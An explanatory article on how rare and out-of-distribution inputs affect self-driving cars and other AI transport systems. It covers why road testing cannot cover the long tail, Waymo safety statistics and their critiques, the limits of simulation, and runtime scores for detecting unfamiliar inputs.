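# Rare and unfamiliar inputs in AI-driven transport: how operators detect them and respond during service

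## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and who has to deal with it

An AI system that drives a car learns largely from examples. Engineers record images, laser scans and radar returns on real roads, then use them to train a model, which is a program whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until its outputs fit the examples. Companies are using the same method to develop systems that help land aircraft, drive trains and steer ships. These systems work well in conditions like those in the examples. Sooner or later, though, a vehicle encounters something unfamiliar, such as a flooded street, a city whose traffic lights have all gone dark, or an altered road sign.

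An unfamiliar input, also called out-of-distribution (OOD), is one unlike the data on which engineers trained the model. The training distribution is the make-up of that data, such as how many scenes are at night, how many roads are wet and how many cyclists appear. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume the data in service will follow the same distribution as the training and testing data. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on public roads.

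### Damp roads, frozen roads and the long tail

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, illustrates unfamiliar inputs with a two-dimensional chart. Suppose engineers collected driving data only on dry roads and wet ones, perhaps to train a model that estimates how slippery the surface is. The data form two clusters on the chart. A road that is still damp after rain, with no puddles, falls in the gap between them, and the model may treat it as fully dry or fully wet, with no good reason for either. A frozen road falls far outside both clusters, where the training data give the model no basis for an estimate. A real system has many more dimensions, so nobody can find the gaps by eye.

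One common form of the problem is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that engineers train on daytime images and then use at night. The images are darker and have less contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. Faults in the vehicle, such as a blurring camera or a worn mounting that vibrates, can also shift the inputs even though the street has not changed. Other unfamiliar inputs are adversarial, meaning that someone has arranged them to make the system err.

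The obvious cure for a lack of data on damp roads is to collect more, but there are a great many such gaps. Koopman compares the task to working out the payouts of the Powerball lottery from a million purchased tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a million tickets have only about a 1 in 300 chance of including a grand-prize winner, and a model trained on them would almost certainly not learn that the prize exists. Severe crashes are also rare per mile driven, and they matter at least as much. Driving has what statisticians call a long tail, a very large number of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If ten thousand different oddities each turned up once in a hundred million miles, a fleet would encounter one of them every ten thousand miles on average.

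People in the industry call these situations edge cases, but the term causes confusion because companies sometimes use it to suggest that an embarrassing event was too unusual to count. Koopman more usefully defines an edge case as a situation under-represented in the system's training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Examples include a heavy parka in summer and, if the training routes avoided construction zones, a high-visibility vest. Koopman also treats every mistake not caused by faulty equipment as an edge case, which is too broad to help whoever has to fix the fault. Hodge and colleagues distinguish situations that the data did not cover from those that it covered but the model failed to learn. This distinction matters in practice because more examples may not help a model that failed to learn from the ones it had.

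The harder kind of edge case contains only familiar things. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes can look almost alike, and the difference is whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Signs around schools cause similar trouble. A crossing guard's stop paddle applies only when the guard holds it out, and a stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Koopman has also seen stop signs at naval air stations that make road traffic give way to crossing jets. Software might flag a jet as strange, but the scene with the road worker contains no unusual object to flag.

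### Unfamiliar inputs and approved conditions

Every driverless service has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and hours, in which the system is approved to operate. An input can be inside the ODD and still be unfamiliar to the model. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside it, and the model may still not recognise it. The model's learning may also leave out a sign that was in the training images, because the engineers chose training settings that gave the best average score.

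A familiar scene can also fall outside the ODD. If a car is approved to run until midnight, a street at half past twelve is outside its ODD, even though it looks much as it did an hour earlier. An operator therefore needs one check for whether the car is within its approved conditions and another for unfamiliar inputs. Maps, clocks and weather reports can help with the first, but they give no warning of a strange object on an approved street in fine weather.

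### The parts of a driving system and how they fail

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human driver. It works in several stages.

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, usually with radar and often with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Perception software turns the sensor signals into a list of objects in the scene, each with a position and a label such as "cyclist" or "traffic cone". Prediction software estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed, and low-level controllers carry out the plan through the steering and brakes. Hodge and colleagues use a coarser version of this scheme (sense, understand, decide, act) that fits aircraft and ships as well as cars. Some developers now use end-to-end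 learning, in which they train one large model to go from sensor data to driving decisions. The model still has to do the same jobs, but engineers may find it harder to tell which one went wrong.

Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors at any stage. Prediction, for instance, depends on local driving habits. In Pittsburgh, a driver turning left will often go ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light turns green, and a model trained in other cities may have few examples of this. For the vehicle as a whole, most failures are of three kinds.

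The system may fail to detect an unfamiliar person or object, in which case its planning software cannot brake for them. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

The system can also misidentify an object with high confidence. If fair-weather training data contain yellow road signs but no yellow raincoats, a model can label a child in a yellow raincoat as a sign. A student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt could be mislabeled the same way. Many perception models must divide their confidence among a fixed list of labels, with none for "something else", so a strange object can still get a high score under the wrong label. Koopman describes machine learning as inherently over-confident on edge cases. Confident errors are harder to catch than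 uncertain ones, because a low score could prompt the car to slow down.

Finally, the car can perceive everything correctly and still do the wrong thing because its planning software gives an object the wrong priority. With the road worker's sign, for example, the software can correctly detect the person, the pole and the sign but apply the rule for an ordinary stop sign, so the car stops briefly and then drives into the roadworks.

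News accounts often leave it unclear which of these happened. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, have driven into standing water, entered a closed construction zone, and had trouble stopping for school buses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. An outsider who knows only that a car drove into water cannot tell whether the system missed the water, mistook it for wet road, or detected it and kept going, though each problem would need a different fix.

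### Where the systems operate in late 2026

Taxis are the main driverless service on public roads. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles across 15 US metropolitan areas. More than 1,000 of the cars are in Los Angeles, where they keep to surface streets because California has barred Waymo from its freeways since November. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results (Pony AI, 2026, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*). Its rival Baidu's Apollo Go cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, puts Apollo Go in 30 cities,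 which appears to include places where it is only testing.

Tesla arrived more recently. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. The same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates the number of Cybercabs at 1,000. Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026) found 803 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas public register on October 18, including 349 Cybercabs. Tesla also offers rides without a human supervisor in Dallas, Houston and three Florida cities, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*.

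Larger fleets encounter rare inputs more often because they drive more kilometres. At Baidu's rate of driving, a situation that arises once in a million kilometres would come up about 34 times a quarter.

Systems that a human must supervise are far more common than driverless taxis. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), more than 200 times the number of vehicles in the Waymo, Pony.ai and Texas Tesla fleets combined. The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver therefore has to notice and respond to unfamiliar inputs, which nobody on board a driverless taxi has to do.

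At sea, most systems still operate under human supervision. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The voluntary code took effect on July 1, 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. Even a ship with no crew must have a human master who is responsible at all times and able to intervene, as National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships* explains. A mandatory version should come into force on January 1, 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Small uncrewed vessels already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines, but Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, calls the crewless ocean freighter a longer-term challenge. Most recent AI navigation products assist the officers on the bridge,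 although The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes one shipowner that is considering leaving the bridge unmanned on the open ocean.

Aviation and rail have long used automation that does not depend on a model trained to interpret camera images. Airliners can land themselves by following radio beams from the ground, and driverless metro trains run on closed tracks under conventional signalling software. Learned systems that find a runway by camera, or spot an obstacle on an open railway line, are mostly still in development and trials.

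### Who responds when there is no driver

Human drivers encounter unfamiliar things too. They often sense that something is wrong before they know what it is, and slow down to give themselves time. A driverless service has to reproduce that response with a mixture of software, staff and outside supervision:

1. A runtime monitor checks, while the system operates, whether its inputs, outputs or surroundings are trustworthy. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A taxi that halts at every odd shadow is no use to anyone, so this number limits how sensitive the monitor can be.
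2. The fallback is what the system does when it cannot continue its normal task. It aims to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop in a suitable place.
3. Remote assistance is information or advice from a human who is elsewhere and does not steer the vehicle. A remote assistant might confirm, for example, whether a traffic light is red.
4. The operator, the company that runs the fleet and is answerable for it in service, can withdraw cars from certain roads or weather and can change the software.
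5. The regulator can investigate, restrict the service or press for a recall. In the United States a recall is a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA, and a driverless fleet usually remedies the defect with a software update or an operating restriction, with no visit to a garage.

The monitor and the fallback have seconds or less to work. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene, and a software repair or an investigation can take months. The fallback and the remote assistant both depend on the monitor to detect the problem. Koopman regards knowing when to ask for help as a huge technical challenge that is far from solved. If the monitor classifies a confident mistake as normal, the fallback does not start and the remote assistant receives no request. The car keeps driving, and the operator may first hear of the problem from a passenger, the police or a crash report.

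## Why testing before release cannot cover the rare cases

Companies test driverless cars over millions of miles before removing the human driver. This testing finds most of the common problems but cannot find all the rare ones. Fatal crashes happen too rarely for a test fleet to measure their rate, and the situations that might cause them are too varied for the fleet to encounter them all. Operators reply, with some justification, that total harm is what matters and that a simulator can produce rare cases on demand.

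### How many miles it takes to show that deaths are rare

Suppose a car has a fixed chance *p* of a fatal crash in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is very small. If a test fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, engineers conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. Solving e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 3 million miles without a fatal crash, the engineers can claim only that the rate is below one per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the United States is about 90 times lower than that limit.

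In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same answer when 3 is divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

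The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive.

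Less serious crashes are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A company can therefore find out fairly soon whether its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, long before it knows whether they kill people less often.

These calculations all assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change during testing. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), defends RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, but notes that it depends on the system and its pattern of use staying the same. Developers change their software often, so in practice the calculation overstates how much their accident-free driving shows.

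### How many kinds of hazard remain unseen

A clean record also doesn't show what the fleet has yet to encounter. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary fleets, each of which meets a dangerous surprise about once in a million miles. Both are tested for a billion miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, so the developers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, so testing reveals only 1% of them. Fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

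Koopman calls this a heavy-tail distribution, which here means the same as a long tail. It would defeat the "drive/fail/fix" process named in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), the abstract of Koopman's paper on the subject. Nobody has shown which of the two fleets better represents driving on real roads. Both fleets meet surprises at the same rate, so an engineer could tell them apart only by checking whether the same kinds of surprise recur.

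Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are ten thousand kinds of oddity, each met once per 100 million miles, and that a company drives 10 million test miles. It will meet an oddity about once every 10,000 miles, or about 1,000 times in all, including some repeats. The expected number of encounters with any one kind is 0.1, so the chance of meeting that kind at least once is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 9.5%. The company will therefore see about 950 of the 10,000 kinds in testing. Because all kinds are equally common, about 90.5% of later encounters will involve a kind it did not see. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, roughly half Waymo's distance, will have about 200 encounters a week, about 181 of them with kinds not seen in testing.

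More testing helps, at a price:

| Test miles | Share of kinds seen | New encounters per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5% | 181 |
| 100 million | 63% | 74 |
| 300 million | 95% | 10 |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | about 0.01 |

The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each kind of hazard turns up once in 100 million miles. If there were 100,000 kinds and each turned up once in a billion miles, the fleet would still have 200 encounters a week, but after 300 million test miles about 148 of those would be new, compared with 10 in the table. The car's behaviour in these new encounters would be untested, although most encounters with a hazard end harmlessly.

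Nobody knows how many kinds of hazard a real road holds, so nobody can directly calculate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. The chance is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events seen. This is the share of events in a log that would have been new if they had come last, because an event would have been new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log.

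In the example, the number of kinds seen exactly once is 10,000 × 0.1 × e⁻⁰·¹, or about 905. Dividing by the 1,000 encounters gives 90.5%, the same answer as before. A company could run this calculation on its own test log by counting the kinds that appear only once, without knowing how many kinds exist. If most entries in the log are of kinds that appear only once, the testing is far from complete.

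The Good–Turing estimate has weaknesses when applied to driving. Somebody has to decide whether a mattress on the road and a sofa on the road are one kind or two, and finer categories raise the estimate. The log contains only the events that the car or a person noticed. The method also assumes that events arrive independently, but Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give examples that do not, including wildfires, Halloween costumes and clock changes. A fleet could log hardly any new entries in September, then dozens on Halloween.

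### Rare objects in real driving images

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how rare cases are distributed. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, gathered 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets and searched them for 90 classes of rare object or scene, such as donkeys, firefighters, wheelchairs, harvesters and temporarily invalid road markings. Annotators looked at every image because automatic pre-selection could miss the oddest ones, and the work took eight months.

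Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images with released labels, or less than one image in 1,300. Some appear in fewer than 50. Collecting more images of the same sort did not reliably add classes. One source dataset with 100,000 images contained 80 of the 90 classes, but so did another with only 5,068. A third had about 80,000 images and only 56 classes. The choice of places and scenes evidently matters a good deal.

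These image counts cannot be converted into encounters per mile, because one parked fire engine may appear in several frames. They probably also understate the variety of rare cases. People wrote the list of 90 classes in advance, so the counts leave out anything they did not think of, and there is no class for a scene that combines ordinary objects in a strange way.

Embacher and colleagues also tested how well software could find the rare images. The best ready-made method scored 14.27% on a scale where 100% means ranking every relevant image above every irrelevant one. Typical mistakes were returning ambulances in a search for medical staff, or a dirty windscreen in a search for fog. A developer may therefore already have pictures of a rare object but be unable to find them for training.

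### Why the tail never closes

Even if a company could test every kind of hazard on today's roads, its testing would fall out of date because the roads change. Koopman's local examples include chairs left out to reserve parking spaces, detours around long bridge repairs, street closures for foot races and the chaos outside schools on the first day of term. A company can learn the ones that recur every year, but others are new each time, and a fleet that expands to another city meets a different set.

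Software updates also change which inputs are hard, because a retrained model can fail on scenes that its predecessor handled well. One Waymo release, for instance, caused failures around school buses. Koopman, Kane and Black use the term "fault reinjection" for the general problem of a repair introducing a new fault. A company that relies on road testing alone to rule this out has to restart its mileage count from zero after every repair. By that reasoning, a company that has driven 100 million miles on twenty successive releases does not have 100 million miles of evidence about the current one.

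Restarting the mileage count with every release is stricter than necessary, because much of the software stays the same and engineers can analyse what a change is likely to affect. But the company then has to justify how much of the old mileage still counts, using an engineering argument rather than a statistical one. ISO 21448, the safety standard for hazards that arise without an equipment fault, does not require developers to find every dangerous scenario before release.

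### The reply from the crash record

Operators can accept these limits of testing and still argue against waiting until the rare cases are fully known. People die every day in crashes involving human drivers. If driverless cars cause much less harm in total, including harm from unfamiliar cases, delaying their release would lead to more deaths. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

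Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

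Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those involving cyclists 86%. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo made the comparison itself, using methods its researchers have published in a road safety journal. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same areas, and the researchers give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figures, on the assumption that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible. For example, the benchmark cannot account for time of day, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

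The serious-injury result is convincing even though it rests on only about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 58. Given random variation, the true average over that distance could plausibly be as high as 9 crashes, which would still be about 85% below the benchmark. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, as expected from Kalra and Paddock's figures. The Tucson news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled.

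Independent researchers have also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, analysed federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates and read the descriptions to decide which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

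Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied a lot between cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The study does not cover other companies' crash rates because they do not publish their mileage. IIHS's president, David Harkey, also warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Three researchers read and coded the reports by hand, and they do not think anyone can keep doing this as fleets grow.

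Critics have focused on the human benchmark, an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers and many old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that a comparison with this average mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which many newer cars also have. Automatic braking is probably part of the explanation, but it seems unlikely to account for Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo answers that the average is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

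Empty cars also distort the comparison with human drivers by lowering Waymo's injury rate a little. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). An empty car has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person. However, airbag crashes, which depend less on who is inside, fell by the same 82%.

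None of these objections is strong enough to overturn the result. On surface streets in these cities, Waymo's cars very probably injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Infobae also reports a different kind of criticism from Koopman, that dashboards of overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

### What simulation can and cannot supply

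Developers can create rare cases in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. The driving software runs in a computer-generated street, or in a recorded one that engineers have altered. Nobody gets hurt, and thousands of simulations can run at once.

Simulation is most useful when a hazard is rare but known. Suppose road logs show that a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million miles. Engineers can simulate the scene 10,000 times, varying the child's speed, the gap and the light. If the car hits the child in 20 of those runs, the estimated collision rate is 1 in 500 such scenes, or one per 500 million miles. Measuring a rate that low on the road would take billions of miles. Engineers can also repeat all 10,000 runs on each new release, which partly makes up for the mileage count returning to zero.

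The risk estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. The figure of once in a million miles and the mix of speeds, gaps and lighting must come from real roads. If the simulated child is easier for the cameras to pick out than a real one, the estimate will be too low. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists unbiasedness among the requirements for such testing, meaning that neither earlier assumptions nor quirks of the simulator should distort the estimated risk. It also warns against a fixed set of test scenes, because developers end up tuning the software to pass them and become more confident without making the car safer. It proposes adaptive testing instead, which changes the scenes automatically as the software and its weaknesses change.

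A harder limit on simulation is that someone has to think of the scene. In 2018, Koopman said that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Simulators are good at testing what Koopman, Kane and Black call corner cases, which are combinations of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. A computer can work through thousands of these combinations, but it cannot include conditions that nobody gave it as options. Developers can now have generative models invent scenes that no engineer specified, which weakens Koopman's objection. But an invented scene does not show how often it happens in reality, and a generative model has gaps in its own training data. Simulation can reduce the number of unseen hazards, perhaps by a lot, but it cannot show how many remain.

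### How a good average and a dangerous tail can both be true

Most road injuries come from a few common types of crash, such as when a driver runs a red light or is looking at a phone when the car in front brakes. A computer that is never drunk or distracted avoids most of these crashes, so the average injury rate falls a great deal. The rate can fall even if the same computer handles a flooded underpass or a closed lane worse than almost any human would, because such scenes are a tiny share of the miles driven.

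When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, the state's motor vehicle department called them an "imminent hazard" there, while the Los Angeles Times found that their crash rate per million miles was falling. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction zone, but they hit nothing and hurt nobody, so a count of injuries would not include the episode. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers also leaves out freeways. The regulator was reacting to what could have happened to the road workers, which a comparison of past injuries does not measure well.

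Averages from a long-tailed distribution can also look settled when they are not. Nautilus illustrates this with a stream of numbers in which most are small but about one in a thousand is near a million. After a million samples, the average seems steady at about 1,000. Then a single value of 10 billion raises it to about 10,000.

By the rule of three, if a disaster like that has never happened in Waymo's 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one per 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is a little over two a year. This is an upper limit, and the real rate may be zero. At the upper limit, each disaster would have to involve about 18 serious-injury crashes to cancel the benefit in the table above. A disaster of that size would be almost impossible with human drivers, who make their mistakes separately. It is less unlikely in a fleet where every car runs the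 same software, because a storm or a power cut can present hundreds of cars with the same unfamiliar scene.

The average is the better guide for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis at all, and it currently favours them. It is much less useful to an operator deciding whether to keep its cars out of a particular construction zone tonight. Operators also have a commercial reason to worry about single events. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end the programmes responsible. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

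## Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

Testing misses many rare cases, so a driverless vehicle has to recognise them as they arrive. A runtime monitor gives each camera image or laser scan a score, a single number meant to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It raises an alarm if the score falls on the unfamiliar side of a threshold.

Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for how unfamiliar an input is. Some use the driving model's outputs or internal calculations, while others use only the input.

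### Why a classifier can be confident on nonsense

The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier that reads road signs first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label it knows. The softmax function then turns the logits *f*₁ to *f*ₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / (exp(*f*₁) + … + exp(*f*ₙ))

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to the possible signs. It should be high for a familiar sign and lower for anything else, so the monitor raises an alarm when it falls below a set threshold.

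Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it images of random noise. Its average confidence on the noise images was 91%. Confidence was still useful for ranking inputs, because in random pairs of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90% of the time.

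The high confidence comes partly from softmax, whose exponential function magnifies small differences between logits. With two labels, a lead of 3 gives 95% confidence, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Training also contributes, because a classifier learns only what distinguishes its labels from one another. If redness is enough to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, a red umbrella may get a high score as a stop sign.

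Classifiers can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs for a mathematical reason. Many vision networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that classifiers of this type almost always give confident answers far from their training data. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces. As the factor *t* multiplying an input grows, the input eventually stays within one piece, where each logit has the form *at* + *b*. The lead of the top logit then grows roughly in proportion to *t*. With two labels, a lead of 1 gives 73% confidence. Making *t* ten times larger raises the lead to about 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

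A camera image cannot be infinitely far from the training data, because each pixel has a maximum brightness. The proof therefore explains a tendency but does not predict the confidence for any particular street scene. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on distant inputs, with little effect on their ordinary accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a label whose score exceeds the others far from the training data. Both methods are meant for distant inputs, like the frozen road in Koopman's chart, and are less promising for the damp road, which lies between two familiar clusters.

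### Other ways to score an input

The energy score uses the same logits but keeps information that softmax discards:

*E* = −*T* log (exp(*f*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*f*ₙ/*T*))

*T* is a constant called the temperature, which can be set to 1. Energy is low when at least one logit is large, which indicates strong evidence for that label. High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 11, 3 and 2 give the same 99.95% confidence as logits of 7, −1 and −2, but the energies are about −11 and −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) describes a similar pair of real images, with confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. However, energy still depends on the classifier's logits, so if a strange object produces a large logit for the wrong label, its energy is low and the monitor accepts it.

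Other scores use features, the list of several hundred numbers that a network computes to summarise an image before it computes its logits. Similar images should have similar features, so engineers can treat each list as a point in space and measure how far a new image's point is from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the data's own spread. For each label, engineers compute the average feature list *μ* and the covariance matrix *C*, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new feature list *z* from that label is

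*d*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

and the score is the distance to the nearest label. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 0.1. A change of 1 is unremarkable in the first feature (half a standard deviation) but extreme in the second (ten). The method assumes that each label's features form a single oval cloud. If the images of wet roads form a crescent, the oval that best fits them will also cover empty space, and a damp road in that space will look familiar.

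Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this assumption. The monitor stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from the new image to its *k*-th closest neighbour, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. If *k* is above 1, a single odd or corrupted training image cannot make a strange input look normal. The method needs extra memory and time because the monitor has to search a large collection for every frame.

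Both distances depend on the features the network has learned. If it learned that yellow means "road sign", it may give a child in a yellow raincoat nearly the same features as a sign, and no measure of distance will separate them. Hodge and colleagues call this the feature gap, where two things differ greatly in meaning but share a texture or shape.

Reconstruction models can measure unfamiliarity without using the driving model. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on familiar images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the squared difference between the image *x* and the rebuilt image *x̂*, summed over all pixels: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². But a plain grey box on the road may be easy to rebuild even if the training data contained no boxes, while a familiar tree with thousands of leaves may be hard.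 Hodge and colleagues note that reconstruction error is less accurate near the edge of the training distribution, and that combining it with Mahalanobis distance helps.

Density models estimate *p*(*z*), how common a feature list *z* is in the training data, and use −log *p*(*z*) as the score. A Gaussian mixture model adds up several oval clouds of different sizes, so it can fit crescent-shaped data. A normalizing flow is more flexible because it learns a reversible function *g* that reshapes the training data into a standard bell curve, whose density is easy to calculate. The density of a new input is the bell curve's density at *g*(*z*) multiplied by |det *J*|, where *J* is the Jacobian of *g* at *z* and |det *J*| measures how much *g* stretches or squeezes space there. Density models need plenty of data, and the quality of the features limits how well they work.

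Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score performed best on every dataset and model, but the maximum softmax probability performed best overall.

### Setting the threshold

Engineers can set a threshold using only familiar inputs. In conformal calibration, they set aside *n* familiar inputs not used in training, compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. To accept a false alarm rate of *α*, they set the threshold to the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. With 999 inputs and a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is the 950th score.

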